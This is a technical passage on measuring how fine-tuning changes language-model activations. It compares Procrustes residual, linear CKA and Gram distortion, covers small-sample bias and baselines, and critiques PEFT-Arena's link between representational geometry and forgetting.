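If all token vectors have the same length and average to zero in both models, the table of cosines is the centred Gram matrix divided by a constant. Gram distortion is then $\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{CKA})}$ in both cases, because the variances don't change.

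| What fine-tuning replaces | Procrustes residual | Linear CKA | Gram distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hundred weak directions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| The one strong direction | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.41 |

The Procrustes residual weights each direction by its variance, so a hundred equally weak directions count as much as one strong direction with the same total variance. CKA weights by squared variance, so the strong direction counts a hundred times as much as the weak ones combined. Gram distortion agrees with CKA here because it also sums squared entries of an $n\times n$ matrix. If fine-tuning replaced the weak directions with unrelated ones, the residual would be 1.0 if the old and new directions were exactly uncorrelated. In a real sample they would line up slightly by chance, which would lower the residual to about 0.96 with 10,000 rows.

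The duality paper also offers a way to test whether squaring explains a disagreement. Taking the square root of each Gram matrix before computing CKA gives a score $q$ that is much more closely tied to the Procrustes comparison:

$$1-\rho\;\le\;1-q\;\le\;\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

In both cases in the table, $q$ is 0.5, the same as $\rho$. If ordinary CKA is near 1 and $q$ is much lower, the change is mostly in weak directions.

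### What the weighting means for readouts

A model can use weak directions as well as strong ones, so neither weighting is simply correct. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* interprets CKA in terms of linear readouts. Each token gets a random target value, and the readout weights are chosen to maximise the output's overlap with the targets minus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If $z$ is the list of targets, the best output is proportional to $G_0z$ for the base model and $G_1z$ for the fine-tuned one. The average inner product of these outputs over random targets is proportional to $\langle G_0,G_1\rangle$, and normalising it gives CKA.

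Strong directions dominate because the penalty discourages large weights, and a readout needs larger weights to extract the same signal from a weak direction than from a strong one. A CKA of 0.99 therefore means that readouts with small weights give almost the same outputs, on average, before and after fine-tuning. If a later layer has large weights on the weak directions, the signal it extracts from them may still have changed completely.

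Changing the penalty changes how directions are weighted. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) corresponds to penalising the size of the output instead of the size of the weights, and it treats every direction equally, so the Procrustes residual lies between CCA and CKA. The GULP distance of Boix-Adserà and colleagues has a setting that moves it from CCA towards a version of CKA. On image-recognition networks, they found a surprisingly strong correlation between GULP and the Procrustes distance at some settings. The measures can therefore be correlated across real models even though no formula converts one into another.

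### Conclusions that carry over

A small Procrustes residual does push CKA towards 1. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used CKA to compare a model's activations with and without a system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a user's message. They prove that if the centred activations change by a small matrix $F$, then

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\;\le\;\frac{2\|F\|_F^2}{\|X_0^\top X_0\|_F}$$

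plus terms of third order in $F$. The terms proportional to $F$ itself cancel between the numerator and denominator of CKA. Since CKA ignores rotation, we can first rotate $X_1$ onto $X_0$ as closely as possible. The size of $F$ is then the Procrustes error, and the bound becomes $2\sqrt{D_0}\,d_{\text{proc}}^2$. For a residual of 0.05 and four effective dimensions, it is 0.01, so CKA must be at least about 0.99.

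The square in this bound also explains why modest changes often show up in the residual but hardly at all in CKA. Doubling the second coordinate of the four points gave a residual of 0.45 and lowered CKA by 0.14. Stretching it by 10% gives a residual of 0.045, ten times smaller, but lowers CKA by 0.0012, a drop about 120 times smaller.

A small relative change in the centred Gram matrix also forces CKA to be high. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, prove that if

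$$\varepsilon=\frac{\|G_1-G_0\|_F}{\|G_0\|_F}<1,\qquad\text{then}\qquad 1-\mathrm{CKA}\le2\varepsilon^2.$$

They use CKA to detect whether one language model derives from another. For Llama-2-7B and Llemma-7B, a mathematics model derived from it, $\varepsilon$ was 0.1771. The bound allows CKA to fall from 1 by up to 0.0627, and it actually fell by 0.0144, to 0.9856. The limit can be tightened because a vector that moves by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its length turns by at most $\arcsin\varepsilon$, so CKA is at least $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$. For Llemma, this limits the fall to 0.0158, which is close to the actual one.

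These figures illustrate the inequality, but they don't measure how much Llemma's activations changed, because Zhang and colleagues computed them from attention patterns. They took 60 pairs of sentences that differed in one word and summarised how each attention head's pattern changed between the two sentences in each pair. When they used the ordinary attention patterns instead of these changes, CKA for the same two models was only 0.29.

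The inequality doesn't work in reverse. Growth by 1.5 changes the centred Gram matrix by 125% and leaves CKA at 1.

It is harder to infer a small Procrustes error from a high CKA. The Procrustes fit must at least include an overall scale factor, because CKA doesn't change when representations are scaled up uniformly. Even then, CKA may have to be extremely close to 1 for the error to be small. In the example with replaced weak directions, CKA is 0.99, but fitting a scale lowers the Procrustes error only from 1.0 to 0.87.

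The work on decodable information makes it possible to say how close is close enough. It proves that the squared Procrustes distance is at most $\sqrt{R}\,\|G_1-G_0\|_F$, where $R$ is the effective number of directions in which the two Gram matrices differ. Scale both sets of activations so that their Gram matrices have Frobenius norm 1. The difference between the Gram matrices is then $\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{CKA})}$, and the squared norm of the base activations is $\sqrt{D_0}$. Dividing by that norm gives

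$$\min_{s,R^\top R=I}\frac{\|sX_1R-X_0\|_F^2}{\|X_0\|_F^2}=1-\rho^2\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2R_\Delta\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{D_0}},$$

writing $R_\Delta$ for that effective number, to keep it apart from the rotation $R$. Since $R_\Delta$ can't exceed the number of rows, a CKA close enough to 1 does force a small error once the scale is fitted. With the hundred weak directions replaced, $R_\Delta$ is 200 and $D_0$ is about 4, so the bound is 1. That is no constraint at all, because the left side can never exceed 1.

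The bound is nearly exact when the weak directions are very weak. If a hundred of them together account for 0.5% of the variance and fine-tuning replaces them all, the fitted error is 10%, but CKA is 0.99999975. A CKA reported to three decimal places therefore can't rule out a 10% change spread over many weak directions.

### Reading patterns of disagreement

Each combination of scores points to a few possible causes, which further calculations on the same activations can separate.

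| Residual | CKA | Gram distortion | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 1 | Near 0 | No change, or a common rotation | Raw residual before rotation |
| High | Near 1 | Low | Overall growth, or change in many weak directions | Size ratio $c$ and cosine $\rho$ |
| Low | Near 1 | High | A common shift, or one very long token | Gram distortion after centring; all scores without the longest tokens |
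| High | Low | Near 0 | Changed token lengths, or a large shared component | Token lengths; Gram distortion after centring |
| Moderate | Low | High | Change in one strong direction | Error along each leading direction |

When fine-tuning replaces weak directions, the resulting high residual and CKA near 1 are easy to mistake for harmless growth, but $c$ and $\rho$ distinguish the two cases. Uniform growth by a factor of 1.5 gives $c = 1.5$ and $\rho = 1$, while replacing the hundred weak directions gives $c = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, with almost the same CKA. If both differ from 1, splitting the squared residual into $(1-c)^2$ and $2c(1-\rho)$ shows how much each contributes.

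A single token can cause both a high residual and a low CKA. In the earlier example of 101 perpendicular token vectors, shrinking the long one from length 100 to 1 lowered CKA to 0.10 and gave a residual of 0.99, although the other 100 vectors didn't move. Gram distortion was 0 because no vector changed direction. Stretching along the directions in which the vectors already lie gives a similar pattern, as the doubled coordinate showed. So does a real change in arrangement when a large shared component keeps Gram distortion low.

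CKA can also be low when the residual is only moderate. Suppose one direction holds a tenth of the variance and 900 equally weak directions share the rest. If fine-tuning replaces only the strong direction, the residual is 0.45 and CKA is 0.08. If the token vectors also have equal length and average to zero, Gram distortion is 1.35. CKA and Gram distortion square the variance in each direction, so the strong direction dominates both even though 90% of the variance is intact.

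When only Gram distortion is high, a residual of almost exactly 0 suggests that fine-tuning added the same vector to every token's representation. If the residual is small but clearly above 0, a token with a long vector may be masking changes in the others. In the earlier example with one vector of length 100 and two groups of short vectors that fine-tuning rearranged, the residual is 0.14, CKA rounds to 1.000 and Gram distortion is 1.41. Without the long vector, the residual is 1.41 and CKA is 0.

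## Choosing the activations, the texts and the baseline

The Procrustes residual, CKA and Gram distortion all compare two matched activation matrices, so their scores depend on which texts an analyst runs, where in the model they read the activations and what each row represents. With too few rows, two unrelated sets of activations can look only mildly different on all three measures.

### A measurement procedure

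1. Choose the texts before computing any scores, and take them from outside the fine-tuning data. Keep a second set for the last step.
2. Convert each text to tokens once, and feed the same tokens to both models.
3. Choose the layers and modules in advance. Read the same ones in both models, at the same numerical precision.
4. Remove padding tokens, which only fill short texts up to a common length. Set aside each text's first token, which may have a massive activation.
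5. Take the same number of tokens from every text, or average each text's tokens into one row.
6. Subtract each matrix's own mean row. For Gram distortion, compute the score both with and without this centring. Only the uncentred score registers a shift common to all rows, but a large shared component can hide other changes from it.
7. Compute the three measures, the raw residual and the size ratio $c$. Then shuffle the rows of one matrix and compute them again.
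8. Repeat everything on the second set of texts.

Billa followed much of this procedure, using 290 fixed inputs, averaging over non-padding tokens and centring the results. Billa then ranked the training objectives by how steeply change grew with depth. The ranking stayed the same when the fine-tuning was repeated with three random seeds for two of the models. It also stayed the same when random Wikipedia sentences replaced the inputs.

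Researchers who want to study how a model represents its answers as well as its prompts can still use identical tokens by running both models on one fixed set of answers. Answers written by the fine-tuned model are more typical of that model than of the base, so it makes sense to run both models on a set of answers from each and report the scores for the two sets separately.

### Module outputs and the residual stream

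A large change in one module can look small when measured in the residual stream. Suppose an MLP's output is a tenth as long as the stream vector it is added to, and fine-tuning replaces it with an unrelated output of the same length. The raw residual is about 1.41 at the MLP output but only about 0.14 in the stream. Later layers may still depend heavily on that MLP's output.

A module's output can change when its own weights haven't, because changes in earlier layers alter its input. Feeding the base model's recorded inputs to the fine-tuned module shows how much of the change comes from the module itself.

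Even within one layer, the choice of module can reverse a conclusion. The averages that Huang and colleagues report for full fine-tuning at layer 9 include these:

| Place in layer 9 | Procrustes residual | Linear CKA | Gram distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query projection | 0.169 | 0.965 | 0.029 |
| Value projection | 0.195 | 0.931 | 0.195 |
| MLP output | 0.117 | 0.898 | 0.211 |

The MLP output changed least according to the residual and most according to the other two measures.

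Some models mix attention layers with other kinds, so not every layer has a query or value projection. *Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied such a model and compared activations at the output of each whole layer, a point that all the layers share.

### Token rows or text averages

Because averaging a text's tokens shrinks whatever they don't share, the same fine-tuning can look severe in token rows and moderate in text averages.

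Suppose the part shared by a text's tokens accounts for 10% of the variance and independent token-specific parts account for the other 90%. Suppose also that fine-tuning leaves the shared part alone and replaces the token-specific parts with unrelated ones of the same size. With many token rows, $\rho$ is about 0.1 and the Procrustes residual is 1.34. Averaging 100 tokens per text reduces the token-specific variance from 90% to 0.9% of the original total. The shared part then makes up 92% of the remaining variance, and the residual falls to 0.41.

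Averaging activations over each text suits questions about topic or style, while using one row per token suits questions about what the model computes at each position. A third option is to use only the last token's activation, which in most language models can draw on the whole text. This gives one row per text without averaging, but the result depends heavily on how the text ends.

### Which texts to use

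The texts should match the question. Huang and colleagues ran both general and target-domain texts but used the general ones to study forgetting, because a change on mathematics texts after mathematics training could be what the model learned. But the difference between the two kinds of text may be small. In a separate analysis of the MLP output weights at layer 18, they measured how far the weight changes moved the module's output relative to its original size. For each of six families of fine-tuning methods, the squared movement was on average 1.02 to 1.29 times as large on general texts as on target texts.

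Another choice is whether to use a chat template, which surrounds the user's message with fixed markers and often standard instructions. The rows no longer match if only the fine-tuned model gets the template. If both get it, each model produces the same activations for the opening template tokens in every text, because a token's activations in these models depend only on that token and the ones before it. With 161 texts and 20 opening template tokens, 3,220 of each model's rows contain only 20 different vectors. Those rows should be left out. It is also worth running the texts both with and without the template, since a base model may have had little training on the markers.

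Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested how much the choice of material matters in speech, where the right answer is known independently. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract give vowels a measurable arrangement. For 15 languages, they measured how well 27 representations of sound reproduced this arrangement. The representations came from trained speech and audio models, simple descriptions of the sound spectrum, untrained networks and an image model. Each row was the average of many recordings of one vowel, and the main score was a rank correlation between two tables of distances, as in RSA.

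On the English vowels, a trained speech model beat a simple spectral description by 0.0545. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets of the 28 vowel categories at each of several sizes. Results from two random sets of five categories differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the model's advantage. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the average advantage by only 0.005.

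The rule for excluding recordings also affected the comparison. In Polish, excluding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds reduced the spectral description's lead from 0.047 to 0.002. An analyst who discards short texts makes a similar choice.

RSA, CKA and the Procrustes measure mostly agreed about the 27 representations, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97, but the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 when the untrained networks and other controls were left out. The title's claim holds better for the size of a difference than for rankings. Among 16 trained and spectral representations in English, rankings from two random sets of 14 vowels correlated at 0.84, while RSA and Procrustes rankings correlated at only 0.64. Rankings from random sets of five vowels correlated at 0.31.

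These magnitudes may not carry over to language models, especially when the rows are thousands of tokens from varied texts. They are most relevant when each row averages a category, such as one topic or one benchmark. Four summary statistics of the spread of a set of vowels explained only about 10% of the variation in results. A general description of the probe set therefore can't replace publishing the texts and the exclusion rules.

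### Too few rows make unrelated activations look similar

Suppose $X_0$ and $X_1$ are unrelated, with every entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited rows, CKA would be 0, and the Procrustes residual and Gram distortion would both be $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. With a finite number of rows $n$ and $d$ columns, the values can be very different from these.

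For CKA, each of the $d^2$ entries of $X_1^\top X_0$ is a sum of $n$ random products, so its square averages $n$ and the squared norm is about $nd^2$. In $X_0^\top X_0$, the $d$ diagonal entries are close to $n$, and the squares of the others average $n$. The squared norm is therefore about $n^2d+nd^2=nd(n+d)$, and the same is true of $X_1^\top X_1$. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

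An approximation that Murphy and colleagues cite for two random matrices gives almost the same result, $d/(n+d+1)$, when the widths are equal.

The Procrustes residual is low for a geometric reason. In a very wide space, random rows are almost perpendicular and almost equally long, and a rotation can carry one such set of rows almost exactly onto another. To estimate the remaining error, write $G_0=dI+E_0$, where the entries of $E_0$ are typically of size $\sqrt d$. The symmetric square root of $G_0$ is then about $\sqrt d\,I+E_0/(2\sqrt d)$. If $n\le d$, a rotation can turn $X_0$ into this square root, padded with zero columns, and another can do the same for $X_1$. The difference between the two square roots has about $n^2$ entries with variance $2d/(4d)=\tfrac12$, so the squared error is about $n^2/2$. Dividing by $\|X_0\|_F^2\approx nd$ gives

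$$d_{\text{proc}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{2d}}.$$

This argument is for $n$ much smaller than $d$, but random-matrix theory gives the same formula for any large $n$ up to $d$.

For Gram distortion, the cosines between different rows have mean 0 and variance about $1/d$. The diagonal of the base table contributes $n$ to its squared norm, and the other entries contribute about $n^2/d$. In the difference between the two tables, the diagonals cancel and the other entries contribute about $2n^2/d$. So

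$$d_{\text{gram}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2n^2/d}{n+n^2/d}}=\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+d}}.$$

Huang and colleagues used 161 general texts in their weight analysis, and Qwen2.5-7B has a width of 3,584. With one row per text, two unrelated point clouds of 161 points in 3,584 dimensions would have a CKA of 0.96, a residual of 0.15 and a Gram distortion of 0.29. Anyone who saw those numbers for a fine-tuned model would probably think it had changed only mildly.

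| Rows ($d=3{,}584$) | Linear CKA | Procrustes residual | Gram distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 3,584 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

These are calculations for idealised data, not measurements from a study. For more rows than columns, the residuals come from a longer random-matrix formula.

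Real activations are less affected because most of their variance lies in fewer directions. If the 161 rows varied equally in only 20 directions, CKA would be 0.11, the residual 1.19 and Gram distortion 1.33. For CKA, the effective number of dimensions $D$ can replace $d$ in the formula, even when the directions have different variances.

The bias also affects activations that are still related. Suppose fine-tuning keeps a share $a$ of the variance in every direction and replaces the rest with unrelated noise. Expected CKA is then about

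$$a+(1-a)\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With $a=0.5$, 161 rows and 3,584 columns, CKA is 0.98 instead of 0.50. CKA may still rank several fine-tuned models correctly if they are compared on the same texts and module, but the differences between them will look far too small.

Comparisons between models of different widths are riskier. Billa says a unit-norm Procrustes distance of $\sqrt2$ means the representations are essentially uncorrelated. But with 290 rows, unrelated Gaussian clouds would be only 0.43 apart at BERT-base's width of 768, and 0.19 apart at OPT-6.7B's width of 4,096.

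### Debiased CKA

Most of the excess similarity comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. Diagonal entries are squared lengths, so they are positive in both matrices even when the models are unrelated. In that case, corresponding off-diagonal entries are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so their products cancel on average.

Debiased CKA therefore sets both diagonals to zero and uses a different centring formula for the other entries. If $g_{ij}$ is an entry of the Gram matrix after this step, the adjusted entry for $i\ne j$ is

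$$\tilde g_{ij}=g_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_l g_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_k g_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}g_{kl}.$$

The diagonal stays at zero. The score is the cosine between the two adjusted tables, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated data give values scattered around 0.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with random matrices of 1,024 rows and 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, but debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at the same images. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the images barely lowered ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for some brain regions when the scans and images matched.

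The correction applies only to the bias from having few rows. A strong direction or one very long token vector can still dominate the score, and neighbouring tokens from one text still aren't independent.

Gram distortion can be corrected in a similar way by leaving out the diagonal, which gives about 1.41 for unrelated Gaussian clouds whatever the number of rows. The Procrustes residual has no equally simple correction. One option is to fit the rotation on half of the texts and measure the error on the other half. This needs many more rows than columns, so with a small probe set the analyst would first have to reduce the activations to their leading principal components.

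### Baselines for a score

Shuffling the rows of one matrix shows what the score would be if the two models had nothing in common beyond the overall shape of their activations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns this into a correction for any similarity measure. It shuffles the rows many times (200 times in its simulations), takes roughly the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold $\tau$, and rescales the observed score $s$:

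$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. In the example where fine-tuning replaced half the variance, $\tau$ would be about 0.96, and the inflated CKA of 0.98 would become about 0.5, which is the correct value. The paper found that its correction closely matches debiased CKA. When the rows are tokens, the shuffling has to preserve their grouping into texts, for example by exchanging whole texts of equal length.

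The method also gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the two representations are unrelated. This is of little use for studying fine-tuning, because we already know that a fine-tuned model's representations are related to those of the original model.

Choosing the layer after seeing the scores is also a problem, because the highest score among many layers tends to be high by chance, and correcting it is difficult. Shi and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that calibrating the maximum over layers changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for one family of language models. Calibration didn't reverse the trend when the layer was fixed in the middle or at the end of the model. The most changed layer of a fine-tuned model is also chosen for its extreme score, so the result needs to be checked on new texts.

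Shuffling gives the score for no relationship. Other baselines show how large a score can be when little of importance has changed.

Comparing the base model with a copy of itself at another numerical precision gives a lower limit for a meaningful change. Tu and colleagues compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a model and found an average CKA of 0.993 across layers and 0.983 at the last layer. Rounding to 4 bits is severe and lowered the model's scores on three benchmarks by 1.4 to 4.1 points, so comparing 16-bit and 32-bit versions would better estimate the effect of harmless rounding.

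Fine-tuning twice with different random seeds shows how much of the change is particular to one run. If the two runs change the activations by equal amounts but in unrelated ways, the raw residual between the two fine-tuned models is about $\sqrt2$ times the raw residual between either model and the base. A much smaller ratio means that the runs changed the activations in similar ways.

For a claim about damage, the most useful comparison is a **harmless fine-tune of equal size**. The analyst trains the base model on ordinary text until its weights have changed by the same relative amount as those of the model under study, then checks that its general benchmark scores haven't fallen. If the harmless fine-tune's CKA is as low as that of the model under study, low CKA alone is not evidence of lost ability. The weight changes should match in each layer as well as overall. One way to arrange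 this is Billa's equal-step control, which rescales every update so that its norm is 0.1% of the norm of the layer's weights.

### Uncertainty

Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so an error bar that treats them as independent will be too narrow. For example, if the measured quantity has a correlation of 0.05 between tokens of the same text, an average over 161 texts of 200 tokens each (32,200 tokens) is only as precise as an average over about 2,900 independent tokens. A standard error that assumes independence is then too small by a factor of 3.3.

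Resampling whole texts avoids this. The usual bootstrap draws 161 texts with replacement, keeps all the rows of each, and repeats the full calculation, including the centring and the rotation. But each draw includes only about 102 different texts on average, which worsens the few-row bias and pushes the scores towards "no change".

A grouped jackknife mostly avoids the problem. Divide the texts into $g$ equal groups, say ten, and recompute the score $g$ times, leaving out one group each time. If $\theta_j$ is the score without group $j$ and $\bar\theta$ is the average of these scores, the standard error is

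$$\sqrt{\frac{g-1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g}(\theta_j-\bar\theta)^2}.$$

We can compare two fine-tuning methods by leaving out the same texts for both and applying the formula to the difference between their scores. Some texts raise or lower both scores together, and taking the difference removes this shared variation. The standard error still measures only the variation from the choice of texts, so a claim about a fine-tuning method in general also requires several training runs.

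## Geometry and forgetting in PEFT-Arena

PEFT-Arena, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, compares fine-tuning methods by what a model forgets as well as what it learns. Most of the methods are forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of new ones, usually fewer than 1% as many. Huang and colleagues use the three measures to offer a possible explanation of why some methods forget so much less than others.

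### The experiment

PEFT-Arena fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller, instruction-tuned Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. For SFT, it trained each model on either 50,000 mathematics examples or 23,000 medical examples. The learning rate was $2\times10^{-4}$ for all PEFT methods and $5\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. Each configuration ran only once.

The forgetting score is the percentage-point drop in a model's average score on three general benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), Natural Questions, or NQ (short factual questions), and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

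The activation analysis covers five methods: full fine-tuning, OFT, LoRA, and the LoRA variants PiSSA and MiLoRA. It uses one checkpoint for each combination of method, model and subject, for a total of 20. For each checkpoint, PEFT-Arena ran the base and fine-tuned models on texts from the same three general benchmarks and recorded the outputs of eight modules: the query, key and value projections and the MLP output in layers 9 and 18. This gives 160 rows of data, each pairing one module's geometry scores with the checkpoint's forgetting score.

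| Measure | Pearson correlation with forgetting | Spearman correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes residual | 0.711 | 0.568 |
| Gram distortion | 0.485 | 0.361 |
| Linear CKA | −0.761 | −0.711 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their ranks. All the signs fit the hypothesis. The averages by method, at the MLP output of layer 18, point the same way:

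| Method | Procrustes residual | Gram distortion | Linear CKA | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.128 | 0.191 | 0.934 | 7.81 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.243 | 0.856 | 15.97 |
| MiLoRA | 0.164 | 0.248 | 0.865 | 16.35 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.250 | 0.865 | 17.31 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.866 | 0.440 | 34.56 |

OFT has the least distortion and forgetting, and PiSSA has by far the most of both. The three methods in between are hard to tell apart.

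### How OFT changes a layer

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced OFT for image generators in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*. They suspected that the angles between a layer's neurons hold much of what a network has learned, where a neuron is the set of weights that produces one output coordinate. OFT rotates all of a layer's neurons together, which keeps those angles fixed. When they dropped the requirement that the transformation be orthogonal, the model failed to generate realistic images. Zeju Qiu, Weiyang Liu and Bernhard Schölkopf worked on both this paper and PEFT-Arena, so it would be good to see another group repeat the comparison.

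Training can't adjust the entries of a rotation matrix freely, because the matrix would soon stop being a rotation. OFT instead trains a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top=-Q$ and computes the rotation from it with the Cayley transform:

$$R=(I+Q)(I-Q)^{-1}.$$

Transposing $Q$ flips its sign, so $R^\top=(I+Q)^{-1}(I-Q)$. Since $I+Q$ and $I-Q$ commute, the factors in $R^\top R$ cancel, giving $R^\top R=I$. Training starts from $Q=0$, where $R=I$ and the model is the base model.

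A rotation of $d$ coordinates has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, or about 6.4 million at Qwen2.5-7B's width of 3,584. OFT reduces this by splitting the coordinates into blocks of size $b$ and rotating each block separately, which takes $d(b-1)/2$ parameters, or 55,552 with blocks of 32. Larger blocks let OFT change the model in more ways.

*Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (2025) describes a faster version, OFTv2. According to *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (2026), OFTv2 approximates the Cayley transform with the first few terms of a series, so $R$ is generally not exactly orthogonal. An orthogonality defect of 0.01 lengthens a vector by at most half a percent, which would be small compared with an average residual of 12.8%.

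### Rotating the inputs does not rotate the outputs

OFT isn't guaranteed to score well on the Procrustes residual. OFT rotates weights and the residual removes rotations, but the two rotations act on different sides of the weight matrix.

Huang and colleagues write OFT as $W=W_0R$. A module that used to turn an input column $h$ into $W_0h$ now turns it into $W_0Rh$, so $R$ rotates the input before the old weights act on it. The inner product of two outputs changes from

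$$h_i^\top W_0^\top W_0h_j\qquad\text{to}\qquad h_i^\top R^\top W_0^\top W_0Rh_j.$$

These agree for all possible inputs only if $R^\top W_0^\top W_0R=W_0^\top W_0$. This holds for every rotation $R$ only if $W_0^\top W_0$ is a multiple of the identity, which means that all the singular values of $W_0$ are equal. The singular values of trained weight matrices are far from equal, which is why PiSSA and MiLoRA can choose between large and small ones.

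Suppose the inputs are the four points used throughout, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and $W_0$ doubles the first coordinate. The outputs are $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees before applying $W_0$ gives outputs of about $(1.41,0.71)$, $(-1.41,-0.71)$, $(-1.41,0.71)$ and $(1.41,-0.71)$. The two lines through opposite points were perpendicular and now cross at about 53 degrees. Although the update is orthogonal, the Procrustes residual is 0.43, CKA is 0.74 and Gram distortion is 0.60.

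OFT multiplies the weights on the right, as $W_0R$. This preserves the singular values of the weights and the angles between neurons, but not the angles between the outputs for different tokens. Multiplying on the left, as $RW_0$, would only rotate the outputs, so the residual would be 0 for unchanged inputs. The inputs also change, because OFT alters earlier layers too. OFT's low residual in the language models is therefore an experimental finding.

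### Why movement misleads

A simpler measure would have put OFT in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues define capability-conditioned spectral drift, which measures how far a change in one module's weights moves its outputs on a given set of texts. With $h$ for the base model's inputs to the module and $\Delta W=W-W_0$,

$$\text{drift}=\frac{\text{average of }\|\Delta W\,h\|^2}{\text{average of }\|W_0h\|^2}.$$

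PEFT-Arena computes the ratio for the MLP output weights of layer 18, using 161 general texts. The ratio compares squared lengths, so its square root is easier to interpret. MiSS, in the table below, is another method related to LoRA.

| Method | Runs | Drift, in thousandths | Square root of drift | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiLoRA | 4 | 0.7 | 2.7% | 16.35 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4 | 1.2 | 3.4% | 17.31 |
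| LoRA | 16 | 1.2 | 3.5% | 15.70 |
| OFT | 16 | 7.8 | 8.8% | 11.20 |
| MiSS | 8 | 19.3 | 13.9% | 18.13 |
| PiSSA | 4 | 89.4 | 29.9% | 34.56 |

OFT's weight changes moved the outputs about two and a half times as far as LoRA's, yet the OFT models forgot less. MiLoRA's weight changes moved the outputs least, but its models still forgot more than OFT's. Across 68 SFT checkpoints, the Pearson correlation between drift and forgetting was only 0.347.

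Huang and colleagues conclude that OFT moves representations while preserving their relations to one another. That may well be right, but comparing a drift of 7.8 with a residual of 0.128 doesn't quite show it, because the two are measured differently. The drift compares one module's old and new weights on the same inputs, whereas the residual compares full runs of the two models and so includes changes in all the earlier layers. The drift is also squared, and it is averaged over 16 OFT runs, while the residual is averaged over four.

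LoRA's weight change at this module moved the outputs by about 3.5%, but the residual there was 18.1%, even after the best rotation. Centring can account for some of the gap, because it removes any shared component from the denominator. The rest probably comes from changes that earlier layers made to the module's inputs.

The Procrustes improvement described earlier would directly test whether OFT mostly rotates representations. If it does, alignment should remove a much larger share of OFT's movement than of LoRA's, but the study reports no values for this improvement.

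### Twenty cases at most

The correlations use 160 rows, but these come from only 20 checkpoints, each with a single forgetting score repeated across eight rows. Measuring more modules gives more information about each checkpoint's geometry but adds no new cases of forgetting. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.711 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.78 with 160 independent cases, and about 0.39 to 0.88 with 20. Even the wider interval is optimistic, because the approximation assumes data without extreme outliers.

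PiSSA is an extreme outlier. A label that is 1 for PiSSA and 0 for every other method uses no activations, yet it has a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with forgetting and a Spearman correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.711 and 0.568 for the Procrustes residual. The label's correlations were calculated from the published benchmark scores, with a block size of 32 for OFT. The residual's correlation is therefore little evidence that it can distinguish among the other 16 models. CKA had stronger correlations than the label on both measures, so it probably does carry some information about them. The obvious check would be to exclude PiSSA, but the study reports no correlations without it.

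Pooling the two base models also complicates the correlation. With LoRA, Qwen lost 7.75 points after mathematics training, while Llama lost 28.77 after medical training. Forgetting was generally higher in Llama, so a measure could correlate with forgetting merely because it tended to be larger in Llama. Computing the correlation separately for each model and subject would remove this effect, but each correlation would then rest on five checkpoints.

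Among the methods in the middle, ranking by residual gives the wrong order for forgetting. Full fine-tuning has a lower average residual than LoRA (0.164 against 0.181) and a slightly higher CKA (0.865 against 0.856), yet it forgot more (17.31 against 15.97). Its residual is lower in seven of the eight modules and tied in the other. Its CKA is higher in only three, so the reversal is less consistent for CKA. The difference in forgetting is small given that each method was run only once in each of four settings, and LoRA forgot more in one of them, Llama trained on mathematics.

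Gram distortion has the weakest overall correlation, but it ranks all five methods correctly at the MLP output of layer 18. This is probably luck, because it does so nowhere else and the gaps between its middle three values there are only 0.002 and 0.005.

The remaining contrast is between three groups: OFT, PiSSA and all the other methods. Many properties of these methods would correlate with forgetting in the same way.

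### Why PiSSA did so badly

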